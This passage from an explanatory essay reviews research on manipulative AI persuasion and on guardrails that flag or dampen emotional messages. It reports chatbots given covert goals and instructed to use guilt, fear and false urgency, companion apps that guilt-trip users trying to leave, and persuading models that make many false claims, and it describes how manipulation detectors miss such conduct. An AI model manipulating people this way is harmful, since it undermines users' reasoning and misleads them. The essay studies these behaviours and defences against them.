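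| Topic and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Tactic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In public policy, among people who read cards, 174 flipped and 379 didn't, which gives odds of 0.46. Among people who talked to Gemini when it had only a covert goal, 232 flipped and 276 didn't, which gives odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 / 0.46, or about 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking to Gemini had the same effect as reading the cards.

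When the chatbot was given tactic instructions, the odds ratio for strengthening a belief, compared with the cards, was 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in public policy and 1.04 in health. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, her summary of the research for Google DeepMind, that the AI was least effective on health. But much of the difference between topics comes from the cards. The share of people who strengthened their belief after talking to the chatbot with these instructions was fairly similar, at 56 per cent in finance, 49 per cent in public policy and 59 per cent in health. The finance cards had very little effect, while the health cards, which participants took to be reviews from focus groups, strengthened beliefs about as often as the chatbot did.

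Actions changed less than beliefs. In public policy, 40 per cent of people signed the petition after talking to a Gemini model instructed to use manipulative tactics, against 34 per cent after reading cards. In finance, 62 per cent invested their bonus after talking to the model, against 52 per cent after reading cards. The differences in donations, requests to see an adviser and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

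Results also varied by country. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate. These comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, and the policies discussed varied by country. They are good evidence that the effects of one-sided information differ by country, but much weaker evidence about what the chatbot added in each.

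### More tactics, similar results

To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a covert goal.

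Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but the share of people who flipped their belief rose only from 46 to 49 per cent, and the share who strengthened it from 55 to 56 per cent. Neither difference was significant. In finance, the instructions made a significant difference to whether people strengthened their belief, but not to whether they flipped it. The instructions made no significant difference to people's actions in any of the three topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict success.

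The instructions did make a difference in the health conversations, where 55 per cent of people flipped their beliefs when Gemini was told to use tactics, against 41 per cent when it had only a covert goal. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how many Gemini used in health, or whether they caused the difference. People who talked to the goal-only version about health also found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, rating its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the version with tactic instructions. The researchers suspect that Gemini's own safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions. The version with tactic instructions may have changed more minds because it was more pleasant to talk to.

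The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of tactics. Only the goal-only version was told not to deceive people, so the two versions differed in more than their tactics. A good argument can also change a belief, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and not "manipulative efficacy". Even so, if guilt and fear were very effective at changing political opinions, tripling the number of replies with manipulative tactics should probably have changed the results by more than a few points.

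### Can a detector tell who will change their mind?

The PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues tested whether detectors can pick out the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Its 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

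The study had six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a harmful or prosocial hidden goal and pursued it with or without a profile of the participant. At each turn in these conditions, it could use one of three randomly chosen tactics or none. In the other two, it was a neutral assistant, again with or without a profile.

Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. A smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people gave 15.8. Those averages include the neutral conversations, so they don't measure the effect of manipulation. People whose chatbot had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01), which is a better sign of that effect.

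Shen and colleagues then ran four earlier detection methods over all the conversations. Verdicts from the prompt based on MentalManip, the dataset of film dialogues, had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (−0.022), and neither did a check for any unethical persuasion strategy (−0.023). Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.137).

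This test was hard for tactic detectors to pass because it measured the size of each belief shift but not its direction. A person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. A fairer test would measure whether people moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing. The detectors may also have mislabelled the tactics, since two trained annotators agreed on the tactic in only 55 per cent of the replies they both labelled. The near-zero correlation could therefore mean that tactics don't matter much, that detectors can't identify them, or some of each.

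Asking language models to predict the shift directly worked better. Four models predicted the person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding details about the person, such as age and personality scores, didn't reliably help.

A guardrail would need accurate predictions about individual conversations, which a correlation of 0.46 does not guarantee. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, missed the true rating by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the shift. Llama 3.1 did worse than that, with an average error of 16.6 points. An operator could perhaps use such predictions to rank large batches of conversations for review, but they are too rough to justify blocking any single one.

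### Fear, guilt and curiosity

Some tactics could work while others backfire, and an average over all tactics would not show the difference. In the DeepMind policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs if Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them if it had maligned a group of people or raised doubts about sources such as the news media. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

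The study does not show that guilt protects people from manipulation, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the individual tactics. Gemini may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The automated judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of harder ones. King says that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harm, but that this needs further research.

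A cleaner test of a tactic changes one message and keeps everything else the same. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, did this with chatbots that try to stop people from leaving. They first studied how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

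Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, used an emotionally manipulative tactic in 37.4 per cent of 1,000 replies. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used no such tactic in 200 replies. Across all six apps, the share was 31 per cent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, followed by suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

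These figures are shares of farewells, not of all conversations, and many users close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, one with Flourish and two with chatbots outside the audit, users said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and more often in long ones. The tactic therefore reaches the most engaged users most often.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows average behaviour after the reply.

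| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care…" (no tactic) | 16 | 0.2 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm in role play | 63 | 1.6 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?…" | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?…" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?…" | 42 | 0.9 |

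Every tactic kept people on the app longer than a plain goodbye did. Since the researchers assigned the replies at random, the tactics must have caused the difference. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing. The strongest tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the strongest result. Anger explained some of the extra messages in all five tactic conditions, but not the extra time, because annoyed people tended to send a short complaint and leave. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. Among people who replied at least once, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. One person told a chatbot that had pleaded with them, "You take care of yourself too."

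The most effective of the five replies had hardly any emotion in it, and the most emotional plea worked least well. A filter that measures emotion, like Chang's DIKE, would probably let through "I want to say one more thing", as would a tactic filter that read only that sentence. It is a hook because the user has just said goodbye, so a filter would have to read the previous message as well.

Guilt might still work on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt after a single 15-minute chat with a new one. Asking someone to stay another minute is also a much smaller request than asking them to change a political opinion, so this experiment doesn't contradict DeepMind's. Together, the two experiments suggest that tactics can readily influence a quick, minor decision, such as whether to send one more message, and that their effect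 on considered beliefs is harder to find.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

If emotional tactics don't explain most of the belief change in these conversations, the number of factual claims may, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final opinions, on a 100-point scale, and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

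They randomly varied the persuasion strategy in the model's instructions. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. Instructions to present facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Two strategies from psychology did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences without judging them.

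Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

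The number of claims wasn't randomly assigned, so models that made more claims could have been more persuasive for another reason, such as sounding more confident. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), makes that explanation less likely. When the researchers limited the AI's throughput, its advantage over expert human persuaders disappeared. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive.

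Using more facts did not make the models more accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, according to an automated checker that the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and got nearly 30 per cent of them wrong, which is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

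The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of facts it knows. The reader still ends the conversation with a changed opinion and several false beliefs.

A calm message full of facts can therefore persuade people more than one that appeals to their feelings. But strategies like deep canvassing are much gentler than a threat or a guilt trip, so these experiments don't show that facts would persuade people more than fear in a direct comparison. The negative association between fear and belief change in DeepMind's data makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

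This matters for a guardrail because a fact-heavy message can look like rational persuasion. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples sends a polite letter with 20 favourable claims about its loan, six of them false. An emotion filter would score it as neutral, and a tactic filter would find no appeals to guilt or urgency. Few readers would check every claim, though they could in principle, and in a live chat they would hardly have time.

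### What a failed attempt is worth

A defender of tactic filters can reply that whether a tactic works is the wrong test, because a failed attempt is still what Akbulut and colleagues call a process harm. This is a strong reply, since people object to being manipulated even when they see through it, and most would want a friend to stop trying to manipulate them, however rarely it worked.

The reply doesn't settle how serious a failed attempt is, though, and a guardrail needs at least a rough answer. Let p be the probability that a message is manipulative, H the harm that flagging a manipulative message prevents, and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

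p > F / (F + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a bad decision does the reader 10 units of harm, and a guilt trip raises the chance of a bad decision by two percentage points. The expected harm from the added risk is then 0.2 units. An operator who counts only outcomes should flag a message when p is above 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. An operator who also counts the attempt itself as a wrong worth 0.8 units gets a total of 1 unit, and should flag when p is above 0.5.

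These numbers are invented, and the rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated probabilities, which few of the detectors in the previous section come close to providing. The example still shows that when tactics rarely succeed and little is at stake, the case for a low threshold depends almost entirely on counting the attempt itself as a wrong. The two views nearly agree when a great deal is at stake. If the same guilt trip could do 100 units of harm to a reader who is behind on her rent, the thresholds become 0.33 for outcomes alone and 0.26 with the attempt included.

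The laboratory results also provide little evidence about those high-stakes cases. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from causing real harm, such as the loss of a participant's savings. Guilt could also work very well on a few people without this showing in the averages. An operator who cares only about outcomes still has reason to be cautious with vulnerable users.

For someone who cares about process, flagging a message amounts to accusing the sender of trying to get round the reader's reasoning, and a false accusation is itself a wrong. This raises F, and therefore the threshold. The problem is serious because trained annotators often disagree about which tactic a message contains.

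The two views also lead operators to flag different text. An operator who goes by outcomes would set a threshold for each tactic and setting based on measured effects, low for a hook after a goodbye and higher for a clumsy appeal to fear in a political chat, and would spend much of the budget on checking facts. An operator who goes by process would flag the appeal to fear as readily as the hook, and would allow a long list of true and relevant facts however many people's beliefs it changed. Google DeepMind already applies an outcome-based test to whole models. King describes an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

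## Lowering emotional intensity while keeping the facts

Blocking version B of the loan letter would stop the pressure but also withhold the interest rate, the fee and the closing date. Dampening could avoid that loss by rewriting the letter to express or arouse less intense emotion while keeping its facts the same. Version B is an easy case because a program only has to delete the last two sentences, "Hurry, time is running out!" and the one about the reader's family, to produce version A word for word.

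A careless rewrite of the same letter could do harm. Suppose the program also deletes "Our fee is $150", perhaps because its instructions ask for a shorter text. The result, version C, is calm, but the reader can no longer work out the full cost of the loan, which she could at least do with version B. Anyone who uses dampening as a guardrail therefore needs a way to check whether the rewrite kept the facts.

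### The factual core

The factual core of a message is the set of checkable claims it makes. In version B these are the amount, the single repayment after twelve months, the 9 per cent interest, the $150 fee and the Friday closing date. A rewrite can fail in three ways:

- It drops a claim, as when the fee disappears.
- It changes a claim, for example by turning "$150" into "a small fee".
- It adds a claim, such as "Our rates are among the lowest in the country."

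A slight rewording can change a fact. "The offer may close on Friday" looks much like the original sentence, but it makes a definite deadline uncertain. To prevent this, *MANTIS* (2026), which rewrites news articles to test fake-news detectors, instructs the model to remove emotional wording, moral judgement and mockery without making any fact more or less certain.

A faithful rewrite keeps the original's claims, even when they are inaccurate. If a lender wrote that the interest rate was 9 per cent when it was 19, a faithful rewrite would repeat the 9. Correcting the figure is fact-checking, and a rewriting program that also corrected figures without marking the change would leave the reader unable to tell what the lender had written.

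### Comparing claims before and after

Checking a rewrite against the factual core takes five steps.

1. List the claims in the original, including names, numbers, dates, how certain each claim is, and anything the reader has to do by a deadline.
2. Rewrite the message.
3. Have a person or a different model list the claims in the rewrite without seeing the first list.
4. Look for each original claim in the new list, to find what the rewrite dropped. Then look for each new claim in the original list, to find what it added. Two claims that nearly match point to a change.
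5. Send every mismatch to a person, who can restore the claim, accept the difference or reject the rewrite.

A checker has to confirm both that the rewrite's claims come from the original and that the original's claims appear in the rewrite. Every claim in version C also appears in version B, so someone who checked only the first would find nothing wrong.

The checker should also be independent of the rewriter. A model that treats a fee as a minor detail could drop it when rewriting and then fail to notice that it is missing when checking. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a dataset of hate speech paired with inoffensive versions, used the same language model to rewrite each text and to judge whether the meaning had survived. It compared the model's answers with a similarity score, but two automatic checks can agree with each other and still disagree with people.

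An operator could save people's time by first letting the model retry a failed rewrite. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of how content and style affect essay scores, used an automatic verifier to compare rewritten essays with the originals. When a rewrite failed, the model tried again with an instruction to preserve the meaning strictly. Second attempts were rare because the verifier found few failures, though an unreliable verifier could have missed some.

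### What automatic measures miss

Most studies of rewriting use quicker checks than a list of claims. The most common is semantic similarity. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is often the cosine similarity of the two lists, the same calculation used for the emotion vectors of the loan letters.

Similarity measures how much two texts have in common overall, so one wrong figure in a long letter barely affects it. A 2025 competition in text detoxification, which means rewriting toxic comments politely, shows how little a lost fact might cost. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes one of the entries, gives the scoring formula:

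score = fluency × (0.4 × similarity to the input + 0.6 × similarity to a human rewrite) × non-toxicity

Suppose a rewrite gets 0.95 for each of the three factors, for a score of 0.857. If dropping a number from the text lowers its combined similarity to 0.92, the score falls only to 0.830. The system could make up the difference by raising non-toxicity from 0.95 to about 0.98.

*Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) compares similarity scores with human judgement. The researchers deleted much of each text and had a language model reconstruct it. Four annotators checked 54 reconstructions, marking each fact as preserved, distorted or missing and noting anything the model had invented. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, tended to rise with the number of surviving facts (a rank correlation of 0.776). But reconstructions made from only a tenth of the material still scored about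 0.84, even though just 3 per cent of the facts had survived.

The result shows that a score of 0.84 doesn't mean that a text kept 84 per cent of its meaning. It doesn't show that dampening destroys facts, because those texts had lost far more than a dampened letter normally would.

Textual entailment is a stricter test. A program decides whether the second of two texts follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). If the original comes first, the test can detect changes and additions in the rewrite, but not omissions. Putting the rewrite first doesn't solve this when the program compares whole texts, since the test would then fail every rewrite that had removed some pressure. For example, version A doesn't entail version B, because nothing in A implies that a loving reader would sign tonight.

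The table gives the results one would expect for four rewrites of version B if each check worked well.

| Rewrite | Similarity | Does the rewrite follow from version B? | Does version B follow from the rewrite? | Claim-level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | High | Yes | No | Passes |
| Version C | High | Yes | No | Fee dropped |
| Version A with a $15 fee | High | No | No | Fee changed |
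| Version A plus "Our rates are among the lowest" | High | No | No | Claim added |

Only the claim-level check separates version A from version C. However, it depends on a complete list of claims, so it could miss a claim that the original only implied. It also usually ignores emphasis, so a rewrite that moved the fee into a footnote would pass.

### Chang's immigration example

Chang illustrates dampening with an invented complaint about immigrants "flooding into our country", which cites more than 500,000 illegal entries in the last year. His framework identifies fear, hate and pride in the statement and shifts the emotions towards calm, acceptance and tolerance, which are the midpoints of three lines on the BEAM scale. The table compares the claims in the original and the rewrite.

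| Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants arrive "by the thousands every day" | No daily figure | Dropped |
| They are "stealing jobs" from citizens | The influx affects the job market "in complex ways" | Changed |
| More than 500,000 people entered last year | The same total | Kept |
| They entered "illegally" | They entered "without documentation" | Changed |
| No comparison with earlier years | Immigration has "increased" | Added |
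| Nothing about communities | The influx affects communities | Added |
| Nothing about benefits | "challenges and opportunities" for all residents | Added |

The daily figure was already doubtful. A total of 500,000 a year is about 1,370 a day, while even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year. The two figures could still be consistent, because the original says "more than" 500,000 and its daily figure might include legal arrivals. Dropping the daily figure may have made the statement more accurate, but it made the rewrite less faithful, because readers of the rewrite wouldn't know that the writer had made a questionable claim.

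"Stealing jobs" combines an accusation with a testable claim that immigrants take work citizens would otherwise have. Chang treats the phrase as aggressive language. His rewrite removes the claim along with the accusation, and leaves a statement so vague that hardly any evidence could count against it. The change from "illegally" to "without documentation" is smaller but still matters, because someone can enter illegally with forged papers.

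A more faithful version might read: "Thousands of immigrants arrive every day and take jobs from citizens. More than 500,000 people entered illegally last year." It drops the language of flooding and theft and the praise for "hardworking" citizens, but keeps all four original claims, including the contested ones. A moderator might still object to it, but the objection would be to its literal content, not its linguistic behaviour.

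The choice of target emotions may have caused some of the trouble. Calm is a tone, but acceptance and tolerance of immigrants are attitudes to the subject. A model told to express them may add something favourable, which could explain the "opportunities". BEAM places acceptance and tolerance at zero, as if they were neutral, but moving this writer's text to zero changes the opinion it expresses.

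In the slides for the paper, Chang claims that the rewrite maintained factual accuracy at 95 per cent and reduced "emotional toxicity" by 87 per cent, but gives no method for either number. The final paper contains neither figure and no test of fidelity. The 95 per cent can't be the share of claims that survived, because a text that lost even one claim would need about 20 to score that high. Of the four claims in the table, one survived intact. Accepting the two changed claims as well would give three out of four, or 75 per cent, before counting the additions.

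Chang also misdescribes the rewrite, praising its use of "newcomers" and "a significant increase". Neither phrase appears in the revised statement, so Chang may have been describing an earlier draft.

Chang cites the love-letter experiment and the despairing version of Wordsworth's poem as evidence that such rewrites are feasible. The experiment tested whether a model could change emotion on request, but nobody checked whether the facts stayed the same. In the poem, GPT-4 changed the "opening of the year" to its closing but left the month as March, which is acceptable in a poem, but a similar change to a contract would not be.

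### From Wikipedia edits to calmer news

Research on neutral rewriting is older than ChatGPT. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each showing a sentence before and after an editor revised it to make its point of view more neutral. In one pair, an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game.

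The researchers trained two programs on the pairs in which an editor had changed or deleted a single word. One, MODULAR, estimates which words are biased and then edits the sentence. The other, CONCURRENT, produces the new sentence directly. Crowdworkers compared original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and rated the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

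Readers judged that even the Wikipedia editors' own careful revisions changed the meaning somewhat, scoring them 1.13 on this scale, compared with 1.00 for MODULAR and 0.76 for CONCURRENT. MODULAR removed more bias than CONCURRENT but also changed the meaning more, both on Wikipedia and on political books, news headlines and speeches. There may therefore be a trade-off between removing bias and preserving meaning, but the evidence is fairly weak because the raters agreed less about meaning than about bias or fluency, and only two programs were compared.

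Pryzant and colleagues also found that a standard automatic measure of word overlap was only weakly related to the ratings of meaning. They suggested adding fact-checking to detect when a loaded word was justified. Their system would change a headline in which a politician is "exposed as" unprincipled to one in which he is "described as" unprincipled. If he really had been exposed, the calmer headline would cast doubt on something true.

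A recent system aims at emotion more directly. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, presents MALLET, which rewrites news to be less upsetting. A classifier estimates the probabilities of six emotions, and the "stimulus score" is the sum of three of them:

stimulus = P(anger) + P(fear) + P(surprise)

GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites the text, following instructions to keep every fact, name and number. One mode, BALANCED, produces one neutral sentence. The other, COOL, adds a second sentence of background to help the reader take in the news calmly.

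| Measure, for 800 news texts | Original | BALANCED | COOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stimulus score | 0.482 | 0.419 | 0.389 |
| Similarity to the original | n/a | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Rewrites that follow from the original | n/a | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Rewrites that contradict the original | n/a | 1.9% | 3.6% |

BALANCED lowered the stimulus score by 13 per cent and COOL by 19 per cent, both small effects relative to how much the texts vary. The entailment result for BALANCED is encouraging, but the test checked only whether the rewrite followed from the original, so it couldn't detect dropped facts. COOL adds a sentence of background, and with it most rewrites no longer followed from the original. Inoshita fairly regards the sentence as additional information, not a contradiction. But if the background is wrong, readers can't tell that the journalist didn't write it.

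COOL's lower score also shows a problem with using a classifier to measure success. Inoshita attributes the lower score to the extra sentence, which makes a larger share of the text neutral. A rewriter could lower the score by surrounding a frightening sentence with neutral ones. No human readers rated the texts, and Inoshita acknowledges that the reduction needs checking against people's judgements. BALANCED also made the articles harder to read, because the model tended to choose more abstract words.

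### The Emotion Drift Index

In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose a way to measure how much a rewrite changes a text's emotion. They aim to soften abusive posts by rewriting them in four styles taken from the writing assistant in Microsoft's Notepad: formal, casual, inspirational and humorous.

Their Emotion Drift Index treats each emotion as a point in a space with three dimensions. Valence is how pleasant the emotion is, arousal how intense, and dominance how much in control a person feels. A classifier assigns one of six emotions to the original and one to the rewrite. The drift for that text is the squared distance between the two points, and the index is the average over the whole dataset:

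drift = |v(original) − v(rewrite)|²

EDI = (sum of all drifts) / (number of texts)

Suppose anger has the invented coordinates (−0.6, 0.6, 0.2) and happiness has (0.8, 0.5, 0.4). A rewrite that turned an angry post into a happy one would have a drift of 1.4² + 0.1² + 0.2², or 2.01. A rewrite that stayed angry would have a drift of 0. If half the posts in a dataset went from angry to happy and half stayed angry, the index would be about 1.

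Hasan and colleagues used the language model Phi-3 to rewrite 15,383 posts from HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, and 15,294 from a dataset of toxic comments.

| Style | HateXplain: emotion label changed | HateXplain: EDI | Toxic comments: emotion label changed | Toxic comments: EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 58% | 1.0 | 57% | 1.1 |
| Casual | 60% | 1.0 | 66% | 1.2 |
| Inspirational | 63% | 1.4 | 76% | 1.8 |
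| Humorous | 63% | 1.1 | 71% | 1.3 |

The inspirational style changed emotions the most. According to the classifier, it turned 5,146 of the 6,529 angry HateXplain posts into happy ones. In the formal style, about 40 per cent of the angry posts stayed angry.

A high index doesn't mean that a rewrite is calmer, because the index measures how far the emotion shifted but not in which direction. In the formal style, 904 HateXplain posts went from happy to angry, and each added as much to the index as a post that went from angry to happy. The six emotions also don't include calm, and the researchers made the classifier choose one even when a text had no clear emotion, so a perfectly dampened post would still count as something like happiness or surprise. MALLET's classifier has a similar gap, and Inoshita found that its "joy" score rose as anger fell.

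The starting labels are also questionable. The classifier labelled 40 per cent of the HateXplain posts happy, perhaps because the researchers grouped amusement and approval under happiness, and a cruel joke can amuse its writer.

Hasan and colleagues state that the rewrites preserve meaning, but they report no test of this, whether by similarity score, entailment check or human rating. This is a serious omission because the styles that change emotion most seem likely to need the most invention. It's hard to see how a model could make a furious post inspirational without adding new thoughts.

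A bad rewrite of version B would also score well on the index. An example is "You deserve a fresh start! Sign tonight and give your family the future they dream of." This replaces guilt with hope, which would presumably give a large drift, but it presses the reader as hard as before and omits the price of the loan.

### How readers respond to rewritten text

A lower classifier score matters only if people feel or judge differently. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested whether they do, using software meant to protect hate speech moderators. The study divided 80 participants into four groups to review comments. One group saw the originals, one saw comments with the target hidden, one saw comments with the offensive wording paraphrased, and one had the full tool. Contrary to expectations, the study detected no difference between the groups in fatigue or negative emotion afterwards.

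With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The participants presumably also knew that they were reading hate speech, and may have imagined the harsher wording that the software had softened. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that milder wording always arouses milder feelings.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports that users valued a browser extension that rewrites the harmful parts of posts, because it let them stay in communities they would otherwise avoid. However, users who see only the rewrite cannot easily judge whether it kept the meaning.

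*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) begins with a deliberately difficult test. American conservatives read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news outlet, chosen because other conservatives had found them especially untrustworthy. For each headline, participants saw either the original or a version in which a language model had replaced emotive and moralised words. They rated how trustworthy the headline was, whether the article seemed to tell the whole story, and how willing they were to consider its view. The paper as a whole concludes that language models can make readers more receptive to the other side, but that the models overestimate how well they do it.

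Greater trust can be a problem for a guardrail as well as a benefit. Putting a headline's facts in calmer words doesn't make it more complete. If readers think it does, they are mistaking a calm tone for completeness, and the same mistake would make version C of the loan letter more convincing. A platform that toned down a dishonest sender's messages might make that sender more persuasive.

### Can fact and emotion be separated?

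Dampening assumes that a message consists of facts and an emotional layer that a program can remove. Version B and some journalism fit this assumption well. Most of MALLET's success came from lowering anger by replacing words such as "scorching" and "outrage" with plainer ones. Inoshita also found almost no correlation between how much a rewrite lowered the stimulus score and how similar it remained to the original (−0.039 for BALANCED). He concludes that the two can be controlled independently.

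Inoshita's own results by topic count against that conclusion. BALANCED lowered the stimulus score by about 18 to 21 per cent for sport, business and science, but left it almost unchanged for world news (0.659 to 0.660). He attributes this to words such as "explosion" and "attack", which state what happened. The model kept them, so it preserved the meaning but failed to reduce the emotion. A trade-off could therefore exist without showing up in the correlation, because the model left the emotion in place wherever removing it would have lost a fact. Even if the model had dropped a fact, the similarity score might not have fallen.

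Many words convey both a fact and a feeling. When Pryzant and colleagues directed MODULAR to edit the word "massacre" in a sentence about a historical event, it produced "incident", which is neutral but loses the fact that people died. "The killing of many defenceless people" would keep more of the meaning, and it is still horrifying. "Flooding", when used of people arriving, is easier to replace because a writer can state how many arrived without comparing them to a disaster.

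Numbers can have the same effect without emotive wording. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 63,926 Chinese news headlines and found that 20.7 per cent used a number to shock. If the number is correct, a rewriter can't remove the shock without removing or blurring a fact. It could add a comparison, such as the size of the population, but that would be a new claim, which might also mislead.

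Intense wording can also convey facts. "Leave by the east stairs now or you could die" could be rewritten as "The east stairs are available to those who wish to leave." This keeps the location but omits that the reader has little time and that staying could kill her. Both are factual claims, so a list of claims should include urgency and consequences. "Leave immediately by the east stairs. Staying could be fatal" is a little calmer and keeps the location, the urgency and the danger.

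Toning down a message can remove information that is harder to put in a list, even if nobody objects to the change. If a normally placid engineer writes "I am BEGGING you to shut that valve", her colleagues learn from the outburst how serious she thinks the problem is. A rewriter could replace it with "I consider this extremely urgent", which states her view, but people also write that about trivial matters. Only someone who knew her usual style could tell how much the outburst meant.

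Emotional intensity can be separated from the facts in only part of a message. A program can usually delete an insult or a guilt trip that supports no claim, and it can often replace alarming language with a plain statement of the deadline or risk. But it can't do much about the fear caused by an accurate report of a bombing. This is a reason not to require every message to fall within a fixed range on an emotion scale. A model could meet that requirement on world news only by omitting or blurring what happened. It would be safer to instruct the model to remove emotional wording only where the facts allow.

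### The fee that dampening cannot restore

Version C contains no emotional wording to remove, so a dampening program should return it unchanged. The lists of claims before and after would match and every fidelity check would pass, but the reader would still believe that the loan costs $180.

Repairing the letter requires adding the $150 fee, which isn't in the text. A program could take the amount from the lender's price list if the operator supplied one. Without the list, a language model might guess that there is a fee because loans usually carry one, but an invented amount could mislead the reader as badly as the omission did.

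The rule against additions would also block adding the missing fee, because a checker comparing the new letter with version C would flag the fee as an unsupported claim. An operator who wants to fix omissions therefore needs a separate step with its own rule. For example, the rule could require that any added fact come from a named record and appear outside the sender's text. The reader would then see the lender's letter as written, followed by "Note from the platform: the lender's price list shows a $150 fee."

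## Context, culture and the risk of silencing legitimate emotion

A platform that dampens or blocks messages because of their tone can misjudge them. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord's office, "My children sleep in a room full of black mould and I am sick with rage." An emotion filter could easily flag the letter, although she isn't manipulating anyone. Chang's framework tries to catch such mistakes through a debate in which DIKE flags the message and ERIS challenges the flag based on the local context.

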